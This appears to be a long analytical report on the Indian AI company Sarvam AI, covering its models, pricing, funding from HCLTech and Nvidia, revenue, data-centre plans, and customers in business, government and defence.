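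Kumar called the new version of Sarvam's 105B "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed". Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes Flash-Lite as the fastest and most cost-effective model of its 3.5 generation, so it is the budget option in Google's range. By Sarvam's own account, then, 105B competes in late 2026 with small, cheap models for high-volume work, not with the strongest systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That is a respectable place for a company of Sarvam's size, since work such as answering calls about loan repayments does not require one of the strongest models.

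Price is the clearer advantage. Sarvam charges ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) gives a blended price of ₹13.75, about $0.15, for a customer who sends three tokens for each one received. The post on X compared that $0.15 with $0.85 for Flash-Lite, though Kanchwala's account gives $0.15 as the price of output tokens alone, which is actually about $0.27. A more than fivefold gap would matter to a company handling millions of calls. But Sarvam describes its rates as introductory and guarantees them only until the end of 2026, so they may reflect a wish to win customers as much as the cost of running the model. Faisal also reported that Sarvam had doubled the number of tokens it can generate per second on one GPU, which would account for some of the price cut.

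### Speech and documents

A Samvaad phone call uses three models in sequence: one converts the caller's speech to text, a language model generates the reply, and a third converts the reply to speech. Because the delays add up, Sarvam and Nvidia required the 30B language model to produce the first token within a second and each later token within 15 milliseconds for 95 per cent of requests. At that speed, a 128-token reply takes less than three seconds, and the speech can start before the reply is complete.

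Saaras, the transcription model, is probably Sarvam's most distinctive product. Transcription is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. In June 2025 Saaras V2.5 had a rate of about 22 per cent on IndicVoices, a collection of real speech in Indian languages, according to Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3*. That is roughly one mistake for every four or five words. Sarvam reported that the model still beat the leading general models, so the test is evidently hard.

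Version 3 extended Saaras from 11 Indian languages to 22 and let it transcribe while the caller is still talking. Sarvam trained it on more than a million hours of audio, Business Standard (2026) reported. In Sarvam's tests, it made fewer errors than competing systems on Svarah, a collection of Indian-accented English, and on IndicVoices, where its lead was wider in the smaller languages. Sarvam unveiled version 4 at the end of July and now uses it in its transcription service. Version 4 can separate people who talk over one another. Sarvam's website advertises accurate transcription in 12 Indian languages, not 22, so customers may want to check that it covers the ones they need.

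Sarvam Audio, which is built on a language model of 3 billion parameters, takes in speech directly, without a separate transcription step. According to Sarvam's figures in Business Today (2026), it made fewer errors on IndicVoices than OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It led whether the transcript kept the exact spoken words, tidied up numbers and formatting, or mixed English with an Indian language. The mixed-language result is the most relevant to a call centre, because people in Indian cities often switch languages within a sentence.

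Bulbul turns text into speech and offers voices in 11 Indian languages. At the July event, version 4 produced laughter, excitement and emphasis. Kanchwala described these as natural and cinematic in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. A live demonstration is weak evidence because the company picks the sentences. A buyer would learn more by playing recordings to its own customers.

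Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Vision* is a 3-billion-parameter document model that reads scanned text, charts and complicated tables. According to The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta*, Sarvam tested it on olmOCR-Bench and OmniDocBench for English and on its own benchmark for Indian languages. In February, Sarvam reported leading scores on all of them. The English results are more persuasive because other people designed those tests, but the Indian-language results are more relevant to Indian offices, which have many land records and handwritten forms.

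### Prism, the decision model

On 3 November 2026, Sarvam published Prism, the "decision model" that the press reported the next day. It picks one of several options and gives a confidence level instead of writing out an answer. A company might use it to send a complaint to the right department, sort documents or check whether another AI agent has done its job. Sarvam built it on 105B and released the parameters under the same permissive licence.

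Prism responds in 44 milliseconds on an Nvidia B200, according to webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI. The B200 is a very expensive chip, and customers with cheaper hardware should expect slower responses. Prism averaged 71.8 over three benchmarks, the highest of the 25 decision models Sarvam tested that responded in under 100 milliseconds. Slower models may well be more accurate. On Sarvam's internal test in Indian languages, Prism scored 82.5, against 75 for Perplexity Decider v1.2.

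Prism's confidence figures could be more useful than its speed. When it was at least 90 per cent confident, it was wrong 2.2 per cent of the time in English and 4.4 per cent in Indian languages, less often than its stated confidence implied. An insurer could let it handle those cases automatically and send the others to staff. The Indian-language error rate is acceptable for routing calls but not for refusing claims. The labour saved depends on the share of requests that reach the 90 per cent threshold.

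Sarvam also reported that Prism gave the same answers to all 2,000 questions in a test when the order of the options changed. The system first sorted the options into a fixed order, so the model received the same question each time. This is sensible engineering, but the result doesn't show how the model itself reacts to a change of order.

### The trillion-parameter plan

At its first developer conference, at the end of July 2026, Sarvam announced that it was training a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. Kumar said the model would compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and Kanchwala reported that the company expected it within six months. Devendra Chaplot, whom Kanchwala described as an adviser, was to help guide the work.

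The headline on Kanchwala's article was about a promised price five times lower than that of global rivals, and the article's figures are for 105B. Sarvam then priced that model at $0.80 per million blended tokens, against $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures cannot show what the larger model will cost, since Sarvam had not finished it.

If the new trillion-parameter model activates 40 billion parameters per token and learns from 15 trillion tokens, training it would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb above. That is roughly five times as many as 105B needed, for a model with nearly ten times as many parameters. Memory is the harder problem for customers. Compressed as tightly as the November version of 105B, the new model would take up about 620 gigabytes and need at least seven of the 96-gigabyte cards. Few Indian companies would want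 to run it themselves, so Sarvam would have to host it for most of them.

The bigger doubt is about the new model's quality. Kumar's chosen fields include coding, where the February 105B did worst in independent tests, and size alone would not close that gap. By early December the new model had not appeared and 105B was still Sarvam's flagship, although the six months run until the end of January 2027. In late November Kumar promised several releases within two weeks, but these were for vision, speech and small devices.

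### Will the lead in Indian languages last?

Sarvam's best argument is that it works on problems the largest companies have little reason to prioritize. It has collected a million hours of audio, designed a tokenizer for Indian scripts and tuned its models for people who mix Hindi with English. The Iris Lab's *The Indic model file* (2026) provides some outside evidence for this. Developers who had run a Sarvam model for months on real support conversations found it warmer in Hinglish than any leading general model they tried, at about a thirtieth of the price. They also found that the model's stated confidence was worthless, with 0.9 given to one fluent but irrelevant answer, and that its Hindi defaulted to a gender nobody had chosen. They traced two of the three worst bugs to their own instructions.

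However, general models already handle the major Indian languages well. Sarvam used Gemini 3 to judge its language test, which makes sense only if Gemini reads those languages competently. Flash-Lite, which Google did not build mainly for India, matched the November version on conversational tests that Sarvam chose. Sarvam's rise from 30.1 to 79.1 in nine months also shows how quickly a determined developer can improve in these languages, and Google and OpenAI have far more people and computing power to use if they decide the market is worth the effort. In August, Dhruvaraj described that market as already crowded with global companies. Sarvam now hosts several foreign models alongside its own, so its customers can compare them directly.

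In written Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, Sarvam's lead over general models is therefore probably small and may not last another year or two. Its lead in speech should last longer, because good recordings of noisy phone calls in many dialects are harder to gather than text, and errors are still common enough for better data to make an obvious difference. The lead should last longest in languages such as Santali and Manipuri, which have little text for anyone to train on. Fewer companies will pay for an AI agent in those languages than in the others, though a government that has to serve everyone might.

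## The HCLTech and Nvidia investments, revenue and chips

Undercutting Google's prices and training a trillion-parameter model both cost money long before they bring any in. Sarvam raised most of its money in its Series B funding round, in two parts during the summer of 2026. The best-known investors, HCLTech and Nvidia, also do business with Sarvam, and their interests only partly match Sarvam's.

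### The funding round

On 14 May, Rakshit Kumar (2026) reported in *HCLTech Plans To Invest $150 Million In Sarvam AI* that HCLTech, India's third-largest IT company, planned to lead a $300 million round. When Sarvam announced the deal on 15 June, it had raised $234 million, including $150 million from HCLTech. The rest came from Bessemer Venture Partners, a new investor, and from Khosla Ventures and Peak XV, which had invested before. HCLTech's stock exchange filing, *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026), gives the terms as ₹1,427.25 crore in cash for 41,421 shares, or 10.46 per cent of Sarvam.

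The second part followed in early August. *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B* (Kanchwala, 2026) draws on a filing with India's company register, which shows that Sarvam issued 20,251 new shares at ₹344,570 each, raising almost ₹698 crore, or about $75 million. Nvidia invested about ₹238 crore, or $25 million, for 1.66 per cent of Sarvam, though press reports often call this whole part the Nvidia extension. Glade Brook Capital invested ₹190 crore, and smaller funds, family offices and individuals supplied the rest.

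The two parts add up to about $309 million, slightly more than the target. The $300 million figure in some reports is the target, and the $234 million figure in others covers only the June money. Dhruvaraj put Sarvam's total funding since 2023 at close to $349 million. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) reported a count by the data company Tracxn, in which Sarvam raised $346 million in 2026 alone, out of $399 million for all startups working on AI for Indian languages. The $346 million is so close to Dhruvaraj's total since 2023 that Tracxn may have included earlier rounds.

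Sarvam's valuation of about $1.5 billion barely changed between June and August. The price per share that HCLTech paid was within two rupees of what the August investors paid. HCLTech paid ₹1,427.25 crore for 10.46 per cent of Sarvam, which valued the whole company at about ₹13,645 crore in June, or $1.44 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used for the payment (about ₹94.7 to the dollar). Adding the ₹698 crore raised in August gives ₹14,343 crore, almost exactly the ₹14,342 crore, or $1.51 billion, that Kanchwala reported. The "$1.5 billion" announced in June therefore seems to have included money that Sarvam had not yet raised.

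Valuations of this kind multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. Nearly all the August shares were preference shares, whose holders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or fails. Ordinary shares lack that protection and are worth somewhat less, so $1.51 billion is probably somewhat too high.

The founders still hold over 38 per cent between them. This is not a majority, as Kanchwala called it, so they would need other shareholders' support to win an ordinary vote. But Indian company law requires a three-quarters majority for the most important decisions, such as changing the company's articles, so the founders can block those if they vote together. HCLTech, whose stake fell to 9.95 per cent in August, cannot block them alone unless its investment agreement gives it extra rights.

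### HCLTech as partner and competitor

HCLTech employs about 223,000 people and had revenue of $14.8 billion in the year to June 2026. Its stake in Sarvam cost about 1 per cent of that revenue. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Sarvam is India's newest AI unicorn after a $234m round* that HCLTech already sells software and services to banks, insurers and governments. Some of these customers hesitate to send sensitive data through American clouds, and HCLTech can now offer them an Indian model.

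The companies have agreed on a rough division of labour. In *Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam*, Agarwal (2026) reports that the founders described a platform-based relationship in which Sarvam builds the underlying AI and HCLTech develops industry-specific products on top of it. HCLTech also expects to build specialised models for its clients, including those abroad. Sarvam gains credibility and a sales force that it could not have hired in several years. A cautious bank may trust a three-year-old supplier more readily if a company it has dealt with for decades stands behind the contract.

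HCLTech has no obvious reason to recommend Sarvam when a rival's product would earn it more. In the *HCL Technologies Limited Q1 FY'27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief executive C. Vijayakumar called the Sarvam investment the most notable of the quarter's partnerships. He then described a new business unit for Google's Gemini Enterprise, admission to an OpenAI cybersecurity programme and a qualification from Amazon's cloud business. HCLTech's website shows *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B* (2026) beside a later announcement of a partnership with Anthropic, under which HCLTech will create a dedicated unit and build Claude into some of its software.

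Vijayakumar described two tiers of how companies will use AI. In the first, a company runs small models, trained further on its own data, on machines it controls. In the second, it sends requests to the strongest models through a gateway that removes sensitive details and tracks costs. His account suggests that he sees Sarvam in the first tier, since HCLTech's other partners already supply the second. This suits Sarvam's 30B and 105B models well. It helps the trillion-parameter model less, because that model would have to compete with those partners in coding and cybersecurity.

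The overlap in services is a more immediate problem. HCLTech has for decades sold the kind of work that Sarvam's forward-deployed engineers do. When both are talking to the same insurer, they have to decide which company does the installation and which bills the customer. If HCLTech does both, Sarvam may receive only a small fee per token, but HCLTech has less reason to bring in customers if Sarvam insists on doing the work itself. Sreedharan is responsible for both forward-deployed engineering and partner firms, so such disputes should come to him. Rival IT services companies may also hesitate to sell Sarvam's products if doing so would enrich a competitor.

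An investor that is also a reseller can make a young company's sales look healthier than they are. Sarvam's revenue in its last financial year was less than $5 million, which HCLTech could match with about three hours of its own sales. A sharp rise in Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2027 would be much stronger evidence of demand if it came from customers with no stake in the company.

### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

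Nvidia's engineers helped build Sarvam's models before Nvidia bought shares. According to an Nvidia customer case study, Sarvam's early GPU clusters were unreliable during month-long training runs, and a failure could destroy data. Thousands of chips work on one calculation in such a run, so one fault can stop them all and force the engineers to return to the last saved copy. The chip manufacturer's help is valuable with such problems, though Nvidia published the case study partly to advertise that help. The shareholding may also give Sarvam earlier access to new chips when supplies are short, but neither company has announced such a promise.

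Kanchwala described the investment as a commercial bet on continued demand for Nvidia's chips in India. The money may come back to Nvidia fairly quickly, because Sarvam said it would spend part of the August funds on computing, and its systems run on Nvidia hardware. Even if Sarvam rents its GPUs, part of the rent pays for chips that someone else bought from Nvidia.

Nvidia's stake is too small to align its interests closely with Sarvam's. If Sarvam overpays for chips by ₹100, Nvidia receives the ₹100 and loses about ₹1.70 in the value of its shares. HCLTech would lose about ₹10 if it overcharged Sarvam by the same amount, for example for data centre space. Both investors would therefore still profit from charging Sarvam high prices, and Nvidia has hardly any financial reason not to.

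Nvidia and Sarvam also have different interests in what Sarvam builds. A trillion-parameter model takes far more GPUs to train and run than a more efficient version of 105B, although the efficient version might earn more from Indian call centres. There is no evidence that Nvidia has pushed Sarvam towards larger models, and its 1.66 per cent stake would give it little formal power to do so. The investment is more likely to keep Sarvam's engineers writing software for Nvidia's chips, which would make it expensive to switch to another supplier, including any Indian one that emerges later.

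### Revenue, losses and the price of the shares

HCLTech's filing is the best public source on Sarvam's sales. It gives no revenue for FY24, ₹1.50 crore for FY25 and an unaudited ₹45.10 crore for FY26, which ended on 31 March 2026. Inc42, an Indian news and data company that covers startups, lists revenue of ₹29.1 crore for FY25, almost twenty times HCLTech's figure. The difference may be interest, which databases often include in revenue. Sarvam had raised about $40 million before 2026, and at 7 per cent a year that sum would earn roughly ₹24 crore if most of it was still in the bank. HCLTech's figure is the safer guide to what customers paid because it comes from a formal disclosure about a company whose shares HCLTech was buying.

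At ₹94.7 to the dollar, ₹45.10 crore is about $4.8 million, so a valuation of $1.51 billion is about 317 times a year's revenue. Investors could justify that price only by expected growth. If Sarvam's revenue doubled every year, it would reach about ₹1,443 crore in FY31, and the August 2026 valuation would then be ten times revenue. At that multiple, which would still be high for many software companies, the investors would have waited almost five years without a gain. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach a similar level in FY29.

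Sarvam's thirtyfold revenue growth in FY26 is limited support for such hopes because it started from ₹1.50 crore, about what two or three experienced engineers cost in a year. Almost any successful product launch would have multiplied revenue that small. One large government contract or a dozen medium-sized corporate ones could have produced the entire ₹43.6 crore increase.

Krutrim, India's other AI startup valued at more than a billion dollars, reported revenue of about ₹300 crore for FY26, according to Daily Excelsior's *Krutrim announces strategic pivot to AI cloud services*. For Krutrim, an extra ₹43.6 crore would have been growth of less than 15 per cent. It also reported its first annual profit, with a margin of over 10 per cent, after pausing its chip design work and becoming a cloud company that rents out computing. This is somewhat encouraging for Sarvam because it shows that Indian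 customers will pay for AI infrastructure. It is less encouraging about demand for models, since Krutrim's profit came from a different part of the business.

FY26 ended before Sarvam's busiest months, so its revenue has probably risen a good deal since. In June it reported that API calls had tripled in three months to 10 million a day, but such usage can bring in little money. If each call used 1,000 tokens at the blended price of ₹13.75 per million that Sarvam introduced in November, 10 million calls a day would earn about ₹5 crore a year. Many of the calls are for speech or translation, which are priced separately, so the actual figure could be several times larger. Sarvam would still need much more income from its voice agents and other applications than from selling tokens.

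The filing contains no figure for profit, loss or costs, but a rough estimate suggests that Sarvam almost certainly loses money. Inc42 lists 425 employees, who would cost about ₹128 crore a year at an assumed average of ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) each. Sarvam can also use about 2,000 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs. Running them all year would cost ₹245 crore at ₹140 per GPU per hour, the IndiaAI Mission's price for the older H100, and Blackwell chips should cost more. Together, these staff and computing costs would be more than eight times FY26 revenue. Public subsidy may cover part of the computing cost, as it did for the first large models.

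The Series B brought in roughly ₹2,900 crore, which would pay those bills for more than seven years. But Sarvam wants 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, which would cost over ₹1,200 crore a year to rent at the same hourly price. With no increase in staff or sales, the round would then last a little over two years. Sarvam can afford to expand its computing only if revenue or new investment follows fairly soon, which is the clearest financial reason for it to hire a senior head of business in late 2026.

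### The GPUs Sarvam has and the ones it wants

Dhruvaraj reported in August that Sarvam had access to about 2,000 Blackwell chips and aimed to reach 10,000. "Access" can mean owning chips, renting them or receiving them through a government allocation, and who paid for some of Sarvam's GPUs later became part of the dispute over its Token Factory service. There is no public order or delivery date for the 10,000 chips.

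In February, Sarvam signed an agreement with the state of Odisha that provided for about 25,000 GPUs in a 50-megawatt (MW) centre, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. The table uses that ratio to estimate power needs for the GPUs for which Sarvam has given no power figure.

| Computing | Stage reached | Who pays | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 Blackwell GPUs | Available to Sarvam by August 2026 | Only partly public | About 4 MW (estimate) |
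| 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | Target | Not announced | About 20 MW (estimate) |
| Data centre in Odisha | Memorandum of understanding | HCLTech, with state assistance; most of the money unassigned | 50 MW for the whole park; the centre's share not announced |
| Data centre in Tamil Nadu | Memorandum of understanding | Sarvam, according to press reports | 20 MW |

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do and usually does not oblige anyone to spend money. Indian states sign many of them at investment summits, and some of the projects are never built.

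### Odisha

The Odisha plan has changed considerably since Sarvam first signed it. India TV (2026) reported that Sarvam and the state agreed on a $2.3 billion "Sovereign AI Capacity Hub" on 6 February 2026. *Odisha's Rs 20,000 Cr AI Hub to Transform from Mines to Mind* gives the same investment as ₹20,000 crore, more than four hundred times Sarvam's revenue for the financial year then ending. In its announcement, Sarvam described a public utility that would serve Odisha's mines and heavy industry and sell computing to other states. It cited Odisha's surplus energy as an advantage.

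HCLTech then took over the expensive part, the data centres. On 13 July, HCLTech (2026) announced that it would invest up to ₹3,500 crore in AI data centres through new subsidiaries, with the potential to reach 50 MW. Eleven days later, HCLTech (2026) said that it would build the first centre in the Odisha park, in partnership with Sarvam and the state, at a planned cost of ₹14,257 crore, including financial assistance from Odisha. Press reports describe this as a $1.5 billion partnership. That figure happens to be almost the same as Sarvam's valuation, so the two are easy to confuse.

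PTI's *HCL, Sarvam AI To Set Up Data Centre, Global Delivery Centre* (2026) described HCLTech as building the centre "with support from Sarvam AI". State officials expected spending on the centre and a separate HCLTech office to take place over five years. Sarvam was leading the project in February but supporting it by July, which was probably wise, because it could not have paid for the centre itself.

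HCLTech's ₹3,500 crore (about $370 million by its own conversion) would cover only a quarter of the planned cost even if all of it went to Odisha. No one has announced where the other ₹10,757 crore will come from or how much of it the state will give. Infrastructure companies often put in a quarter of a project's cost and borrow the rest, so bank loans are a likely source. HCLTech may instead plan to pay for the buildings, cooling and power equipment while another party buys the chips. Spread over 50 MW, ₹3,500 crore comes to ₹70 crore per megawatt, close to the cost of building an ordinary data centre in India, while the February plan came to ₹400 crore per megawatt with GPUs included.

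Lenders will want to know who will use the centre. Vijayakumar told investors in July that HCLTech was in "advanced discussions with clients" to secure some paying demand from the first day, and that HCLTech would use part of the capacity itself. He did not name the clients. Sarvam is an obvious candidate because it wants another 8,000 GPUs, but a lender would hesitate to rely on a tenant with yearly revenue of about ₹45 crore.

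In July, BTW Media listed other missing details: the centre's capacity, power supply, first phase of construction and opening date. A centre that drew 50 MW all year would use 438 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about ₹307 crore at an assumed ₹7 per kilowatt-hour. BTW Media suggested watching for an equipment order, a contractor's appointment or the start of building work as signs that the project had moved beyond a paper agreement.

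The arrangement also affects what "full-stack" means for Sarvam. If HCLTech builds the centre, it will own the computing layer in Odisha and Sarvam will supply models that run on it. HCLTech also uses the term for its own business, and Vijayakumar said the biggest opportunity was "to own the full stack", including the data centres and the models. If a customer bought computing, models, applications and support in one contract with HCLTech, Sarvam would be a component supplier. It could earn good money, but HCLTech would set the customer's price and be the first to learn what the customer wants next.

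### Tamil Nadu

Sarvam had signed its other large state agreement slightly earlier, a memorandum with Tamil Nadu for a ₹10,000 crore Sovereign AI Park. Padmanabhan (2026) reported the agreement on 13 January in *Tamil Nadu, Sarvam AI sign Rs 10,000 crore MoU*. Sarvam is planning the park, which it calls Digital Sangam, with IIT Madras. The park would include research laboratories, space for startups and a 20 MW data centre, enough for about 10,000 GPUs at the Odisha project's ratio of GPUs to megawatts. The state expects 1,000 skilled jobs.

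Sivapriyan reports in *Sarvam AI to invest Rs 10k crore for Sovereign AI Park* that Sarvam itself would make the investment. At ₹94.7 to the dollar, ₹10,000 crore is about $1.06 billion, more than three times what the company raised in its Series B. Sarvam would need lenders or a partner willing to do in Tamil Nadu what HCLTech has offered to do in Odisha, and it has not announced either. HCLTech might be reluctant, because a second centre would compete with its own for government and business customers.

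Neither park is likely to help Sarvam train or launch the trillion-parameter model it promised for early 2027, since large data centres usually take more than a year to build. Sarvam will have to depend on GPUs in existing data centres for that model and for any customers Sreedharan signs in his first year.

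## Customers in Indian business and government

Sarvam sells anything from a few seconds of transcription to a team of engineers who work with the customer for months. It can serve a thousand more developers with roughly its current staff, but each large project needs dedicated staff.

### APIs, packaged products and projects

The API requires the least work from Sarvam. A developer's software sends in a recording, a scanned page or a sentence, and gets back a transcript, structured data or a translation. One customer is Equal AI, an Indian company whose assistant answers its users' phone calls and finds out who is calling and why. Sarvam reported that Equal's requests to its speech recognition models rose from about 555,000 in October 2025 to 234 million in May 2026.

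Packaged products need more setting up. With Samvaad, a company states what its voice agent should achieve, gives it the necessary information and tests it before the first real call. Sarvam's *Voice agents that sound human and deliver results* says this takes less than five minutes, while the Press Information Bureau put it at under 24 hours in February. Either is believable for an agent that reads reminders to a list of phone numbers, but not for one that has to look up a caller's loan. Indus Cowork, the other main package, is an office assistant that analyses figures, drafts presentations, runs weekly reports and connects to more than 100 applications, including Gmail and Slack. It competes with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and Sarvam's strength in Indian speech is little help in office tasks such as spreadsheet work.

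Large institutions often need an agent that works with their own records and rules. For these projects Sarvam sends forward-deployed engineers.

### How the Aadhaar service went live

The voice service for Aadhaar is the best-documented example. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the ID system, wanted to hear directly from residents, including elderly people who do not use apps. UIDAI already let people from industry volunteer to work on its systems, as Raghavan had done for years. According to UIDAI (2025), volunteers from Sarvam worked with its technology centre in Bengaluru to develop and install the service. Volunteering was an unusually easy way into a cautious institution, and Sarvam can't count on a bank to allow it.

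The service began with narrow tasks that a machine could handle by phone. The agent calls people who have enrolled or updated their details, asks about the experience and checks whether anyone overcharged them. It also warns people about suspicious attempts to use their identity. Everything had to run on UIDAI's own machines, on a network with no outside connection, so that residents' data would never leave.

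The agreement took effect on 18 March 2025 and covered ten languages, including English. Sarvam's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians* lists two further uses: age checks for people over 70, and guidance for pensioners who must prove they are still alive.

UIDAI's announcement mentions no payment. It describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding that lasts one year, can be extended by another, and gives UIDAI ownership of the finished system. In August 2026, Dhruvaraj listed the service among Sarvam's deployments, so UIDAI presumably took up the second year, which ends in March 2027. Sreedharan would negotiate any new agreement, and its terms would show what the service is worth to UIDAI.

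### Why such projects are hard to multiply

Sarvam says its engineers install the agent and also help customers decide where to start, change established procedures and win the support of thousands of staff. Little of this work can be reused for the next customer, whereas a model can be copied at almost no cost.

In a 31-day trial in early 2026, the non-profit foundation EkStep gave 20 teams from government bodies and charities free minutes on Samvaad. *Listen at Scale* (2026), by EkStep, Sarvam and AI4Bharat, reports that teams could put an agent into service within hours. Getting accurate answers from it took longer. The Piramal Foundation's agent, which briefed village officials in Bihar and Jharkhand on welfare schemes, was accurate on policy only about half the time in the first phase. Accuracy passed 95 per cent after the team revised the information the agent drew on. Calls in which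 the agent established the official's role lasted 215 seconds on average, up from 47.

A stronger model would probably not have fixed either problem, because someone had to study the conversations and know how village councils work. These were fairly simple outgoing calls, while a voice agent at an insurer may also have to read policy records, follow the regulator's rules and transfer difficult callers to the right department. If the system runs on an air-gapped network, an engineer in Bengaluru cannot log in to correct a mistake. Sarvam's best hope of speeding up is to build new insurance projects largely from parts of earlier ones, but customers who insist on owning the finished system, as UIDAI did, may limit what it can reuse.

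### Reach, use and payment

Sarvam's largest figures are usually for how many people a service could reach. The table lists these figures alongside evidence that people use each service and the type of agreement behind it.

| Customer | Possible reach | Evidence of use | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIDAI | More than 1 billion Aadhaar holders | 40 million residents served, by Sarvam's count | Memorandum for up to two years, with no price given |
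| SBI Life | 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors | Assistant deployed to the sales agents, with no count of users | Commercial partnership, with no price given |
| Tata Capital | Its loan customers | "A significant share" of its calls, plus results from one campaign | Commercial customer, with no price given |
| Integrated Defence Staff | Army, Navy and Air Force | None at signing | Five-year memorandum, with no value given |

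Sarvam's case study of Aadhaar puts the number of residents "served" at 40 million in one place and 40 to 60 million in another, and does not specify whether this includes people who hung up.

SBI Life is one of India's largest life insurers. When Sarvam announced their partnership in February 2026, it expected to reach more than 80 million customers and support over 350,000 distributors (Business Today, 2026). Sarvam's *SBI Life builds AI applications for customer engagement and sales at scale* gives the same numbers but says that the service now reaches those people. Since the numbers have not changed, this suggests that they are the size of SBI Life's customer base and sales force. Even if every conversation Sarvam claims to handle were with an SBI Life customer, it would take 40 days to speak to 80 million people once each.

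SBI Life has given its sales agents a WhatsApp assistant that answers questions about products in 11 languages, calculates premiums, finds underwriting guidelines and produces sales material. The number of agents who open it in a typical week would be a much better measure of its use than the number who have it.

Tata Capital, a lender in the Tata Group, uses Samvaad in English and ten Indian languages and passes difficult calls to staff. Sarvam's *Tata Capital scales multilingual voice AI to elevate customer experience* says that voice AI handles "a significant share" of the company's calling, but gives no percentage. In one loan campaign, MoEngage, a marketing software company, chose whom to contact and Sarvam's agent made the calls. Sarvam reported that about 41 per cent of the customers stayed on the line and spoke to the agent, for 37 seconds on average, and that 7.2 per cent of those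 called were interested in a loan and ready for follow-up.

Sarvam compares that 7.2 per cent with the 1.74 per cent of people who clicked on a phone notification in another campaign, though it acknowledges that the channels differ. A comparison with human callers working from the same list would be more useful. Tata Capital would also need to know how many of the interested customers took out a loan and repaid it.

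Such numbers shrank quickly in the *Listen at Scale* trial, which counted each stage separately. An agent placed more than 1.4 million calls to find out what people with disabilities needed. It connected with about 420,000 people and created just over 51,000 profiles, fewer than four for every hundred calls. Even so, the report's summary credits the programme with "successfully profiling" more than 414,000 people. The National Health Authority's campaign placed over 2.5 million calls to older people about free health cover and found about 230,000 interested in enrolling. Daily enrolments rose 42 per cent during the month, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the rise came from the calls.

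### The defence framework

On 27 October 2026, Sarvam announced a memorandum of understanding with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the Ministry of Defence body that coordinates the three armed services. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026).

The memorandum covers several later projects. According to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026), Sarvam would design, install and maintain applications for operations, training and decision support. The work includes finding targets and combining data between the sensor that detects something and the weapon that fires at it, with people overseeing operational decisions. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists lower-risk areas, such as research, training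 and knowledge management. Work is more likely to start in these areas because a wrong answer from a search tool for manuals does far less harm than a wrong target.

Sarvam keeps its Chanakya division separate from its other business. Business Today's *Sarvam AI unveils ‘Chanakya’ vertical for critical, high-security AI needs* reports that the division is aimed at organisations that avoid the public cloud, and that the company describes the system as suitable for both defence and business.

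The armed forces could become an important customer, because they have strong reasons to avoid foreign suppliers and can pay for long projects. But the framework, which Sarvam signed before Sreedharan arrived, brings in no known revenue until one of the services places an order.

### Two million conversations and ten million API calls

In its November announcement, Sarvam said it had more than 100 organisations as customers. It also claims to handle more than two million voice conversations and about ten million API calls a day, and to have digitised 35 million pages.

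By June 2026 Equal AI was making about 285 million API requests a month to Sarvam's speech models, for roughly 34 million minutes of audio, or about seven seconds per request. A single phone conversation can produce many requests.

That also works out to about 9.5 million requests a day, nearly all of the ten million that Sarvam claims. Equal's audio is about 567,000 hours a month, while Dhruvaraj reported that Sarvam's speech models transcribed over 500,000 hours a month for all customers. In its account of Equal, Sarvam also gives a lower figure, 129 million requests in the latest 30 days, without explaining the difference. Even that is more than 40 per cent of the daily total. Sarvam's API business therefore seems to depend heavily on one young company, which could build its own speech model or move to a cheaper supplier.

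Other totals conflict. In September Kumar told a conference that Sarvam served 400 million API calls a day, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). That is 40 times the usual figure. He may have meant 400 million a month, which is about 13 million a day. He also said voice use over the previous 12 months was 350 million minutes, but Sarvam's website advertises more than 350 million conversations.

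If the figure of 350 million minutes is right, it allows a rough estimate of Sarvam's revenue from voice agents. EkStep's grant gave each of the 20 teams 500,000 minutes and was worth ₹1 crore in total, or ₹1 a minute. At that price, 350 million minutes would bring in ₹35 crore. Commercial customers may pay more than charities, and some of the minutes were surely free, but this estimate is of the same order as Sarvam's total revenue of ₹45.10 crore in the year to March 2026.

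### The argument for owning AI

Sarvam tells companies to own the data, models and agents they depend on. A bank that uses a foreign model over an API sends its customers' words to another company, which can raise its prices, withdraw the model or have to obey its own government. Owning the agents matters because they gradually absorb how the business works, such as which customers to call first, what to offer them and when to involve a person. If all of that sits in a supplier's system, the bank can't easily leave.

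The danger of losing access has become less hypothetical. According to ThePrint's *Why aren’t Reliance, Tata, Infosys using Sarvam yet?* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to block foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, and by the end of the day no customer could use them. Kumar has also argued for data centres outside the reach of the USA Patriot Act, which widened US authorities' powers to demand records.

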